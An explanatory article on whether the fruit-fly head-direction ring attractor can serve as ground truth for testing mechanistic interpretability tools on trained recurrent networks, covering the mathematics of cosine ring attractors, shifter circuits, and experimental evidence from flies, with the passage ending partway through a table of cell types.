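# The head-direction ring attractor as a ground-truth test for interpretability methods on trained recurrent networks

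## The question and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained artificial neural network computes its outputs. Training gives a network thousands or billions of connection strengths that nobody chose by hand. Researchers use interpretability methods to analyze those strengths, or the activity they produce, and describe what the network's parts do, such as one group of units storing a quantity and another updating it. Usually they have no independent way to check that description. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that validating a procedure for checking proposed mechanisms requires testing whether it can distinguish true mechanisms from false ones, but researchers don't know the true mechanisms in the networks that interest them.

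Neuroscience may offer a way around this problem. Flies, rodents and fish have an internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity follows the direction the animal faces (its head direction, or heading). In the fruit fly, researchers have mapped the compass's wiring, recorded its activity and disturbed its parts. The evidence supports a specific mechanism called a ring attractor, in which a loop of neurons sustains one localised patch of activity (the bump) whose position encodes the heading. Artificial networks trained to track heading can develop something similar, so the fly's mechanism might provide the ground truth that artificial networks lack, although we can't assume that a given trained network works the same way.

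Testing tools on a system that people already understand has a precedent in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017). Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, while it booted three video games, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the recordings. They found plenty of structure, some of it surprisingly brain-like, but nothing close to the description of registers, adders and instruction decoding that an engineering student learns. They could see this shortfall only because they already had the correct description.

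### Recurrent networks and training

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units that feed their activity back to one another, so that what the network does at one moment depends on its own recent past as well as on its current input. This gives it a memory, which a compass needs whenever no new information arrives. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Functional and Structural Properties of the Head Direction System*, trained such a network, with 100 units, to track heading. Each unit $i$ follows the equation

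$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W^{\text{rec}}_{ij}\, r_j + \sum_k W^{\text{in}}_{ik}\, I_k + b_i + \xi_i$$

The value $x_i$ is the unit's internal activation, and the list of all 100 values is the network's state. The unit's firing rate is $r_i = \max(0, \tanh x_i)$, which is zero for negative activation and levels off near one for large positive activation. The recurrent weights $W^{\text{rec}}$ set how strongly each unit excites or inhibits the others, and the input weights $W^{\text{in}}$ set how strongly the outside signals $I_k$ drive it. Each unit also receives a constant bias $b_i$ and random noise $\xi_i$. The term $-x_i$ makes the activation decay towards zero when nothing else drives the unit, at a rate set by the time constant $\tau$, which is 250 milliseconds here.

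A computer advances this equation in small steps. Cueva and colleagues used steps of $\tau/10$, or 25 milliseconds, so that, leaving the noise aside, each new activation is 90 percent of the old one plus 10 percent of the current drive:

$$x_i(t+\Delta t) = 0.9\,x_i(t) + 0.1\Big(\sum_j W^{\text{rec}}_{ij}\, r_j(t) + \sum_k W^{\text{in}}_{ik}\, I_k(t) + b_i\Big)$$

Two of the inputs give the sine and cosine of the starting heading, and a third gives the turning speed at every step. Two readout units, each a weighted sum of the firing rates, have to report the sine and cosine of the current heading. (A plain angle would jump from 360 to 0 each time the simulated agent turned past north; its sine and cosine change smoothly.)

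Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs the network on simulated turns and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squared readout errors and a penalty for high firing rates. Cueva and colleagues did not let units connect to themselves, which leaves 9,900 recurrent weights and 600 other trainable parameters. The sum has no term for rings, bumps or a division of labour among units, so any mechanism that gives the right outputs at low firing rates will keep it low.

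### What a mechanistic explanation claims

The starting heading plus the sum of all turns so far predicts nearly everything a well-trained heading network will output, but this sum does not explain how the network computes that output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish behavioural interpretability, which treats the network as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which characterises how the network computes its output. They add that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. A standard example is a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). People might do such sums by carrying digits. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recall that the network had instead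 learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a stricter definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, which sets four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. The explanation must concern the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that a test could refute. A claim about the heading network can meet all four. One such claim is that one set of units pushes the bump clockwise, another pushes it counterclockwise, and the two cancel when the agent is still. If this is right, cutting the clockwise set's connections should make the heading drift counterclockwise while the agent is still. Cueva and colleagues made that cut, and the bump and the reported heading both rotated counterclockwise. The summing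 formula has no parts to cut, so it yields no prediction for this experiment.

More than one explanation may pass such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that, for one fixed behaviour, several circuits could replicate what a network did, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network. The field's usual criteria are therefore too weak to single out one explanation. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

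### Four terms from neuroscience

A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against some variable. A neuron that fires fastest when the animal faces north, more slowly to either side and hardly at all towards the south has a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaks at north. Tuning curves are easy to measure, but it is also easy to infer too much from them. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors in the microprocessor that were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting that brightness.

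An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small push, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A compass must be able to rest at any heading, so a single resting state is not enough.

Lesioning a system means disabling one part and observing what fails. If pulling a fuse puts out the kitchen lights, the lights need that fuse, but the fuse does not produce light. Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For a few others, removal stopped only one game. These transistors perform generic operations such as addition, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

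Degeneracy means that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. For example, in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the compass circuits of the fruit fly and the locust. They found that both circuits can work as ring attractors despite their different wiring. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, and the locust's tolerates more noise.

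Trained recurrent networks also show degeneracy, and they can differ in how they solve a task as well as in their wiring. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions to the same task, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that learned to switch between rhythms. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) searched for unusual solutions by penalising each new network for activity that resembled that of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved classic neuroscience-style tasks by holding information in activity patterns that changed over time instead of in fixed-point attractors. Ordinary training seldom produces such solutions,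 so the result shows only that they are possible.

### Where a correct answer can come from

Researchers have drawn the reference answers for scoring interpretability tools from three sources, including construction and experiment. Ground truth by construction means that somebody built the mechanism into the network, for instance by setting the weights by hand or compiling a program into them. The answer is then about as certain as it can be, but the network is often less realistic. Ground truth by experiment means that scientists inferred the mechanism from measurements and perturbations of a living circuit, as they did for the fly compass. Later experiments can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for using the fly compass as a reference.

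Much of the interpretability literature relies on a weaker reference, the circuit that human analysts found earlier in the same network. Gupta and colleagues call such references laborious to produce and possibly unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a case that supports the concern about reliability, involving small networks trained on group operations, which are abstract rules for combining elements. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. A tool that reproduced the 2023 explanation would have looked accurate in 2023 and less accurate a year later, even though neither the tool nor the network had changed.

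A high internal score is a poor substitute for knowing the correct circuit. The usual score, faithfulness, measures how close the output stays to the original when only the proposed circuit runs normally and the signals from everywhere else are replaced. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on pairs of equally sized circuits, both in networks with built-in mechanisms and in language models that people had analysed before. Among circuits that four discovery methods proposed for the language models, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. In the networks with built-in mechanisms, some candidates scored higher than the true circuit while reproducing much less of the behaviour. These comparisons judged behaviour by agreement with the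 model's answers on fresh prompts, which is only one requirement of recovery.

### Why the compass is attractive

Heading is a single angle that repeats every 360 degrees. *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* describes head-direction cells as conceptually the simplest of the brain's spatial neurons for this reason. The task is also simple, since it consists of adding up turning speed over time (angular-velocity integration). A computer can generate unlimited training examples, each labeled with the correct heading.

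The fly's circuit is also small. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, note that it has far fewer distinct heading-tuned units than theorists thought an accurate ring attractor needed. More importantly, the same cells have been studied in several ways. Recordings show a bump of activity that follows the fly's turns, even in darkness, and stays put when the fly stops. Electron microscopy has produced a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses. Perturbation experiments add causal evidence. In *Coordination through Inhibition*, disrupting the subcircuit that stabilises the activity impaired flies' orientation memory differently from disrupting the one that updates it. Mammals also have head-direction cells, but Noorman and colleagues point out that nobody has yet been able to measure how those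 cells connect to one another.

Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should be the *Drosophila melanogaster* of mechanistic interpretability, a shared network that many groups study in depth. Their criteria include low cost, a repeatable training process, many copies trained from different random starts, and resemblance to a broad range of other systems. Heading networks do well on all of these except the last, because a network of a hundred units that adds up turning speeds has little in common with a language model. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that work on toy models can encourage methods that fail elsewhere.

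### Animal, network and report

A test that uses the compass involves three mechanisms: the one in the animal, the one in the trained network, and the one the tool reports. The report is correct if it matches the network, but someone whose only reference is the animal compares the report with the animal instead.

| Network's mechanism | Tool's report | Report compared with animal | Verdict on the tool |
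|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the animal's | Correct | Match | Pass, deserved |
| Same as the animal's | Wrong | Mismatch | Fail, deserved |
| Different from the animal's | Correct | Mismatch | Fail, undeserved |
| Different from the animal's | Wrong, but describes the animal's mechanism | Match | Pass, undeserved |
| Different from the animal's | Wrong, and describes some other mechanism | Mismatch | Fail, deserved |

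A mismatch therefore does not show whether the tool misread the network or the network uses a different mechanism from the animal's. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 networks, 50 of which develop the fly's mechanism, and its tool identifies the true mechanism in 80 percent of each group. Among the fly-like networks, 40 reports match the fly. Among the others, the 40 correct reports all contradict the fly, and the 10 wrong ones probably do too. The tool would then probably score 40 out of 100 against the fly, although it identified the mechanism correctly in 80 networks.

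A researcher who expects a ring attractor and sorts a network's units by preferred heading before looking at them may see a ring even if the network stores its heading some other way.

The tools available for checking whether the network uses the animal's mechanism are tuning curves, wiring plots, lesions and searches for stable states, all of which Cueva and colleagues used. The test is supposed to judge these same tools or close relatives of them, so using them to establish the mechanism first would be circular. Networks with a built-in mechanism avoid this problem because their builder supplies the reference.

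The animal's side of the comparison is uncertain too. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) finds that two reconstructions of the wiring can differ about as much as two flies do. Whether two circuits use the "same mechanism" also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Cueva and colleagues note that in the fly, the neurons that push the bump around connect one-to-one with the compass neurons. In their trained network, each such unit excites many compass units and also inhibits those on the far side, a connection that experiments had not observed at the time. The two circuits therefore match in function but not in wiring. For a test to be fair, researchers have to specify which level counts before they run the tool.

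## How a ring of neurons can hold and turn a heading

A compass circuit has to keep its bump of activity still while the animal faces any one direction, and move the bump by the right angle when the animal turns. In the mid-1990s Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, proposed a circuit that does both. Neighbouring head-direction cells excite one another strongly and distant ones inhibit one another, so the only stable pattern is a single cluster of active cells, which is the bump. Additional cells push it left or right. They explained the model mostly in words, but if the connection strengths follow a cosine, a few lines of trigonometry are enough to check each step.

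### Holding the bump in place

Place $N$ neurons at evenly spaced angles $\theta_i$ around a circle. The angle is the heading that the neuron prefers, and the neurons need not form a circle in the brain. Let the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ be

$$W_{ij} = \frac{2}{N}\, g \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $g$ sets the overall strength. Neurons whose preferred headings lie less than 90 degrees apart excite each other, and neurons further apart inhibit each other. Without noise, outside input or a nonlinearity, the activity follows

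$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

A negative $x_i$ means that the neuron fires below its resting rate.

Now give the ring a bump of height $A$ that peaks at heading $\varphi$, so that $x_j = A\cos(\theta_j - \varphi)$. The recurrent input to neuron $i$ is

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j = \frac{gA}{N}\sum_j \big[\cos(\theta_i-\varphi) + \cos(\theta_i+\varphi-2\theta_j)\big] = gA\cos(\theta_i-\varphi)$$

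The first cosine in the brackets is the same for every $j$, so the sum contains $N$ copies of it. The angles in the second cosine are evenly spaced around the circle, so its values add up to zero if there are at least three neurons. Each neuron therefore receives its own activity back, multiplied by $g$. At $g = 1$, this input exactly replaces what the decay term $-x_i$ removes, and the bump stays as it is.

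In a ring of eight neurons spaced 45 degrees apart, each neuron has a weight of 0.25 onto itself, 0.177 onto each neighbour, zero onto the neurons 90 degrees away, −0.177 onto those 135 degrees away and −0.25 onto the opposite one. If a bump of height 1 peaks at one neuron, that neuron receives 0.25 from itself and 0.25 from its two neighbours together. The neurons on the far side fire below their resting rate, so they inhibit it less than usual. This adds 0.25 from the pair at 135 degrees and 0.25 from the opposite neuron, bringing the total to 1, which equals the neuron's own activity.

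The calculation works for any $\varphi$, including headings that fall between two neurons, because the ring is symmetric. The weights depend only on the angle between two neurons, so rotating the bump rotates its input by the same amount, and if one heading is stable, all the rotated ones are too. This argument covers every heading in a ring with a very large number of neurons, but in a small ring it covers only rotations that move neurons onto other neurons' positions, which would give eight headings for eight neurons. Here the cosine weights and the linear equation make the headings in between stable as well, but with a nonlinearity they may not be.

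Other weights besides cosine ones also work. Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and Pisokas (2024), in *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, broke the activity around the ring into waves with one peak, two peaks and so on. They showed that a pattern persists if the wiring returns each of its waves with a gain of exactly one, and many bump shapes meet this condition. (The two-peaked wave alone could not serve as a compass, because it looks the same at 0 and 180 degrees.) But for each additional wave it sustains, the wiring also sustains noise of that shape, and in their simulations the noise variance grew in proportion to the number of waves. Cosine wiring sustains only the single-peaked wave. All other waves fade with the time constant $\tau$, so disturbances that distort the bump die out, while those that move it remain.

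### Fixing the height

The calculation also works for any height $A$, so a bump of any height persists. Any stray input could therefore permanently change the height, and the network would lose the heading if the height fell to zero. The stable states of the linear network fill a plane, where a state's direction from the centre is the heading and its distance from the centre is the height.

A nonlinearity can reduce this plane to a loop. Suppose $g$ is a little above one and firing rates level off when a neuron receives strong input. A low bump then gets back more than it loses and grows, while a tall bump gets back less and shrinks, so the height settles where the effective gain is exactly one. In a large symmetric ring, the bump settles at the same height at every heading. This happens for a range of $g$, so $g$ doesn't have to be set precisely.

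Not every nonlinearity fixes the bump's height. A threshold-linear neuron is silent when its input is below a threshold and responds in proportion to the input above that threshold. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, modelled a ring of eight such neurons with no outside input and found that the height was not fixed, since doubling every activity also doubles every input. Noorman and colleagues also used threshold-linear neurons, but gave each the same constant outside input. This input does not grow with the bump, so it sets a scale for the height.

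### Turning the bump

In the model by Skaggs and colleagues, input that excites cells on one side of the peak moves the peak to that side, and stronger input moves it faster. "Rotation cells" supply this input. Each one receives excitation from the head-direction cell at the same angle and from the vestibular system, which senses head movement, and fires only when both arrive. A right rotation cell excites the head-direction cells to its right. During a right turn, the peak therefore shifts right and activates the next rotation cells, which keep it moving until the turn ends.

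The cosine ring makes it possible to calculate the speed. Let two rings of shifter units copy the compass bump and send it back, one ring displaced by $+\delta$ and the other by $-\delta$. A turn raises the gain of one ring to $1+v$ and lowers that of the other to $1-v$. With $\Delta = \theta_i - \theta_j$, their combined connection from compass neuron $j$ to compass neuron $i$ is proportional to

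$$(1+v)\cos(\Delta-\delta) + (1-v)\cos(\Delta+\delta) = 2\cos\delta\cos\Delta + 2v\sin\delta\sin\Delta$$

When the animal is still, $v$ is zero and the two pushes cancel, leaving only the cosine part, which holds the bump. A turn adds the sine part, which excites neurons ahead of the peak and inhibits those behind it. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) reports that the optimal way to rotate a bump in a 25-neuron ring uses the same arrangement, with more input ahead and less behind.

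Dividing by $2\cos\delta$ gives the cosine part a gain of one and leaves the kernel $\cos\Delta + u\sin\Delta$, with $u = v\tan\delta$. When this kernel acts on the bump, the cosine part cancels the decay as before and the sine part contributes

$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = uA\sin(\theta_i-\varphi)$$

A cosine bump that travels at speed $\omega$ without changing shape satisfies $dx_i/dt = \omega A\sin(\theta_i-\varphi)$. The two expressions agree if $\omega = u/\tau$. For $u = 0.5$ and $\tau = 250$ milliseconds, the speed is 2 radians per second, or about 115 degrees per second.

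In a simulation with 25-millisecond steps, like those of the trained network in the previous section, the bump would turn by 2.9 degrees per step. Each step would make it 0.125 percent taller, because a finite step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle. This growth adds up to 5 percent over one second, and the nonlinearity has to remove it.

The result also holds for other symmetric kernels. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, restate a rule from Zhang's 1996 model. If a symmetric kernel $W_0$ holds a bump still, then $W_0 - \tau\omega\, dW_0/d\theta$ moves it at speed $\omega$ without changing its shape, even when the neurons are nonlinear. For a cosine kernel, the added term is $\tau\omega\sin\Delta$, which again gives $u = \tau\omega$.

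The bump has a top speed because the gain $1-v$ cannot fall below zero. At $v = 1$, one shifter ring is silent and the bump travels at $\tan\delta/\tau$. Hahnloser, Xie and Seung derived the same limit in *A theory of neural integration in the head-direction system* for a network of two rings, where $\delta$ is the displacement of the connections within a ring. With $\tau = 250$ milliseconds, a displacement of 45 degrees allows 229 degrees per second, and 80 degrees allows about 1,300. Hahnloser and colleagues concluded that a network with slow synapses needs a displacement close to 90 degrees to follow fast head turns.

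The formula also explains why the bump rotated when Cueva and colleagues cut one set of shifter connections in their trained network. Removing the ring displaced by $-\delta$ leaves $\cos(\Delta-\delta)$, which has a sine part even when $v$ is zero.

### What small errors in the weights do

The linear ring holds its bump only if $g$ is exactly one. A simulation can update the activity by the rule $x \leftarrow x/2 + Wx/2$, which keeps half of the old activity and takes the other half from the recurrent input. With $g = 0.99$, each update multiplies the bump by $0.5 + 0.495 = 0.995$. After 80 updates, or 10 seconds if $\tau$ is 250 milliseconds, the bump has 67 percent of its original height. With $g = 1.01$, it grows to 149 percent in the same time.

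In a perfectly symmetric ring, this loss does not change the heading, because all neurons lose the same fraction and the peak stays where it was. Uneven weights do shift the heading. Suppose the gain is 1 for the north–south component of the bump and 0.99 for the east–west component, a difference that changes no weight by more than 1 percent of the largest one. A bump that starts at 45 degrees, halfway between north and east, keeps its whole northward component but only 67 percent of its eastward component after 80 updates, so it points to 34 degrees. After 400 updates it points to 8 degrees. Almost every heading ends up at north or south, and a nonlinearity that restores the bump's height does not restore its original angle.

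Skaggs and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that small deviations from symmetry would do little harm, but large ones could create strong attractors at a few points on the circle. The problem also affects artificial networks. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* describes its trained models as "knife-edge" ring attractors because a uniform change of the weights is enough to disrupt them.

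Even with precise weights, noise can move the bump, and nothing pulls it back to its old heading. When Noorman and colleagues simulated small, well-tuned rings, the variance of the heading error eventually grew in proportion to time, as in Brownian motion.

Some kinds of unevenness can be corrected. In zebrafish, the cells that Mei and colleagues assigned to the two shifter rings do not cover all headings equally. Mei and colleagues modelled such a ring and weakened each neuron's output in proportion to how many others shared its preferred heading. With this correction, 54 of 1,296 parameter settings tracked heading accurately, compared with 246 when the preferred headings were evenly spread. Noorman and colleagues mention two biological processes that might also compensate for uneven weights: slow adjustment of synaptic strengths that keeps activity near a set level, and synapses that become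 temporarily stronger with use.

### Rival designs

Several ring attractor circuits produce the kernel $\cos\Delta + u\sin\Delta$, or something close to it. They differ in what moves the bump, what sustains it and whether the connections excite or inhibit. Correctly identifying a network as a ring attractor therefore does not establish which of these circuits it contains.

Zhang's model has a single ring and no separate shifter units, and the turning signal changes $u$ by acting directly on the synapses. Hahnloser and colleagues report that Zhang and, independently, Redish and co-workers showed that asymmetric connections whose strength varies with head velocity can integrate that velocity. The model in *A coupled attractor model of the rodent head direction system* (Redish, Elga and Touretzky, 1996) accurately followed a series of head rotations recorded from rats and matched the tuning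 curves of cells recorded during the same rotations.

Hahnloser, Xie and Seung instead removed the compass ring. Their two rings receive opposite turning signals, and each makes displaced connections to itself and to the other. Every unit in the attractor responds to both heading and turning direction, and a signal for heading alone appears only when something downstream averages the two rings. The speed of the bump was proportional to the turning signal over almost its entire range, but only when connections within a ring and between the rings varied with angle by equal amounts. Otherwise the network overestimated or underestimated fast turns. Xie, Hahnloser and Seung developed the two-ring model further in 2002.

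These designs can produce identical heading estimates, but recordings of individual neurons might distinguish them. Mei and colleagues explain that the ring neurons in Zhang's original design respond only to heading, whereas a shifter network must contain neurons that respond differently to left and right turns. In classical shifter models, one shifter ring becomes less active as the other becomes more active. Mei and colleagues showed that both rings can instead become more active during any turn, as long as the difference in their activity stays proportional to the turning velocity. Their analysis of fly and zebrafish recordings favours shifters in both animals, although they could not rule out more elaborate forms of synapse modulation in the fish.

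A second disagreement is over what holds the bump while the animal is still. In the model by Skaggs and colleagues, connections among the compass cells hold it, and the rotation cells only shift it. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of the fly with no attractor inside the compass population. In this model, activity persists because EPG neurons (the compass) and PEN neurons (the shifters) excite each other.

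The cosine ring covers both cases. If the compass neurons have a gain $g_0$ among themselves and the shifter rings return their signals with strength $s$, the bump holds when $g_0 + 2s\cos\delta = 1$ and turns at a speed of $2sv\sin\delta/\tau$. With $\delta = 45$ degrees and $\tau = 250$ milliseconds, weak shifters ($s = 0.1$) require $g_0 = 0.86$ and reach at most 32 degrees per second. If $g_0$ is zero, $s$ must be 0.71, and the top speed is 229 degrees per second. Silencing all the shifters in the Skaggs model should leave a bump that no longer turns, while in the feedback-loop model it should make the bump disappear. Someone who saw the bump disappear might conclude that the shifters store the heading, but in that model storing it requires both populations.

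The signs of the connections can also be misleading. Ring attractors are usually described as having local excitation and distant inhibition, but the zebrafish neurons that Mei and colleagues analysed are all inhibitory, and they connect mainly to cells with roughly opposite preferred headings. In the cosine ring, replacing $\cos\Delta$ with $\cos\Delta - 1$ makes every weight zero or negative. The extra −1 inhibits all neurons by the same amount, and a uniform excitatory input can cancel it. The variation of the weights with angle, which holds the bump, does not change. A search for excitation between neighbours would miss such a ring attractor.

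### How few neurons are enough

Theorists expected an accurate ring attractor to need a great many neurons, and a ring of threshold-linear neurons illustrates why. Only some neurons are active at any moment, and as the bump moves, neurons drop out on one side and join on the other. If the active group's gain is too low, the bump drifts towards a nearby resting point, and if it is too high, the bump drifts away from one. A small ring with ordinary weights alternates between these conditions and has only as many stable headings as neurons.

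Noorman and colleagues proved that this is not inevitable. They used cosine weights plus uniform inhibition and looked for connection strengths at which no heading attracts the bump more than any other. A ring of $N$ neurons has $N-3$ such strengths. For six neurons, in the notation used here, they are $g = 6$, $2$ and $1.2$, with two, three and four neurons active. At $g = 2$, half the ring is silent, so the active half needs connections twice as strong as in the linear ring.

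At one of these strengths, each group of active neurons can hold the bump anywhere along a short stretch of headings. At the end of the stretch, one neuron becomes inactive exactly when another becomes active, and the new group holds the bump along the next stretch, so that the stretches form a complete circle. Four neurons are enough with this kind of wiring, and Noorman and colleagues argue that three could be enough in principle.

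Biswas and colleagues described the same requirement for eight units with four active at a time. The connections among the active four must sustain two patterns with a gain of exactly one, a symmetric bump and a lopsided pattern that is positive on one side and negative on the other. Adding more or less of the lopsided pattern slides the peak through 45 degrees, after which the next four units take over. If the connections sustain only the symmetric bump, the ring can hold only eight headings. Even with full symmetry, a family of weight settings meets the requirement, so a correct description of the mechanism does not determine the weights.

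When the strength $g$ misses a good value, the ring holds and turns a heading less accurately, and the errors can be calculated from the formulas of Noorman and colleagues. With six neurons, a time constant of 100 milliseconds and $g = 1.5$, roughly halfway between two good values, the stable headings lie 60 degrees apart and the bump drifts towards them at about 24 degrees per second. At $g = 1.95$, only 2.5 percent below a good value, it still drifts at nearly 5 degrees per second. The ring also fails to record slow turns, because below a threshold velocity the bump gets stuck at the next stable heading. Above the threshold, the bump moves unevenly. If the turning signal is three times the threshold, the bump's slowest speed is about half its fastest.

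For a given strength, the error a ring can tolerate and its resistance to noise both grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Noorman and colleagues showed that a small ring could work if precisely tuned, but because small rings tolerate less error and noise, they don't claim that the fly's compass works this way. They note that properties of the individual neurons, which their model leaves out, may explain why the fly's bump drifts so little.

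## What experiments have established in flies, rodents and fish

The fly's compass lies in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the brain. One of them, the ellipsoid body, is shaped like a doughnut. Each EPG neuron receives input in one wedge of the doughnut, about 22.5 degrees wide, and sends output to another structure, the protocerebral bridge. Neighbouring wedges correspond to neighbouring headings. Because the wedges form a physical ring, researchers can watch the bump of activity travel round it under a microscope.

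### A bump that persists in darkness

Seelig and Jayaraman reported this bump in 2015. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they held the fly's head still while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. The ball's rotation moved a pattern on the surrounding LED panels, so the scene turned as the fly turned. A microscope measured calcium, which rises when neurons are active, in the input branches of the EPG neurons. The activity formed one bump across five or six of the 16 wedges. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* reports that the bump's width at half its height was about 82 degrees when the fly saw a single bar and 85 degrees when it saw a panorama. The paper used these widths to set the connections in its simulated ring. The bump also followed the fly's turns in darkness, although it slowly drifted from the true heading.

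Later experiments reproduced this result in walking flies, so it is among the best-established facts about the circuit. The results differ in flying flies. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) recorded ten tethered flies in flight. The bump followed the visual scene and persisted when the lights went out, but in darkness it seldom followed the fly's attempts to turn. Kim and colleagues suspected that the tether had deprived the flies of feedback from their halteres, small organs that sense rotation. The circuit can therefore hold a heading while failing to update it, so evidence that it holds a heading does not show that it can also update one.

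### Overwriting the heading

A bump could follow the heading without being an attractor if the EPG neurons only copied a signal from other neurons. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave the EPG neurons a light-sensitive channel and excited a small part of the ring with a laser while imaging all of it. A new bump formed under the laser, and the old one faded away. After they switched the laser off, the new bump settled at a natural height and either stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted away. The circuit therefore sustained a bump that no sensory input had produced.

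Kim and colleagues tested whether the old bump had disappeared because the new one blocked visual input to the rest of the ring. They excited two places at once, keeping the laser power constant at one and raising it at the other. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first, even though the laser was still driving the first. This would be expected if the neurons suppress one another, either directly or through other cells.

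Mutual suppression could also come from a winner-take-all circuit, in which the most active group silences all the others and neighbouring groups have no special relationship. There, a bump that changes position should vanish and reappear at a random position. In the dark, however, the artificial bump slid gradually to nearby positions, as it would in a ring attractor.

Kim and colleagues also tried to infer the shape of the connections. With the cosine weights of the previous section, a bump inhibits the opposite side of the ring most strongly, so a 180-degree jump should take more laser power than a 90-degree one. The power needed did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.102). In Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman said, "Inhibition of the network seemed uniform." The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists,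 but jumps also took less input than the cosine model required. The input needed matched a model with narrow excitation between neighbours and equal inhibition everywhere else.

These experiments are strong evidence that the fly's compass behaves as a ring attractor. The evidence for flat inhibition is weaker because it comes from comparing a limited family of models, all with a bump 90 degrees wide. The method also measures only the net effect of EPG neurons on one another, including any effects that pass through other cells.

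### How PEN neurons turn the bump

The EPG bump in the ellipsoid body appears in the bridge as two bumps, one in each half. PEN neurons receive these signals in the bridge and send them back to the ellipsoid body with an offset of about 45 degrees, clockwise from one half of the bridge and counterclockwise from the other. When the fly turns, the PEN neurons in one half fire more and shift the bump in the direction of their offset. This anatomical offset is the displacement $\delta$ of the previous section.

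*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* tested this arrangement in several ways. PEN neurons from the two halves of the bridge also send branches to a pair of structures called the noduli, where each group is easy to measure separately. In ten flies walking in darkness, the difference in activity between the two noduli correlated with turning speed (average correlation 0.65). In electrode recordings, 12 individual PEN neurons fired an average of 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. The spikes came about 123 milliseconds after the peak in turning speed, so the neurons were responding to turns that had already begun. The neurons were also tuned to heading, as expected of shifter units.

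If PEN neurons pull the EPG bump, their activity should lead it in the ellipsoid body. The researchers labelled the two cell types with different fluorescent indicators and found that the PEN bump led the EPG bump by about 21 degrees during turns of 150 to 180 degrees per second. When they swapped the indicators, the lead shrank to about 7 degrees and no longer increased significantly with speed, so its size is uncertain. In the bridge, the PEN bump lagged the EPG bump, which the researchers' first, simple account of the circuit had not predicted. A simulation that included the time neurons take to respond reproduced the lag.

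The causal evidence comes from two laboratories. Green, Adachi and colleagues reported in *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) that stimulating the shifting (PEN) neurons moved the heading signal, or bump, in predictable ways, and that the compass needed these neurons to track heading properly in the dark. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports the opposite manipulation, in which warming the flies blocked the output of their PEN neurons. The bump became weaker and followed turns less reliably. In the paper's simulation, weaker PEN output made the bump move less, whereas in the flies the bump often drifted. It is well established that PEN neurons can move the bump, but the block could not show whether they are the only cells that do.

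The simulation had nine PEN neurons on each side, and its bump also got stuck during turns slower than about 15 degrees per second, as theorists expect in small rings. The recordings showed no such sticking, so the real circuit must contain something the model left out.

### Synapses and signs

For most of these models, researchers inferred connections from light microscopy. They assumed a synapse wherever the output branches of one cell type overlapped with the input branches of another. In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor* (2020), Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues checked these assumptions by tracing neurons through electron microscope images and marking their synapses. They also sequenced RNA from each cell type to identify its transmitters and receptors. Both matter because the same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending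 on the receptor.

| Cell type | Transmitter and likely effect | Main connections | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Acetylcholine; excites | Excites PEN1, PEG and Δ7 neurons in the bridge, and EPG and PEN neurons in the ellipsoid body | Carries the bump |
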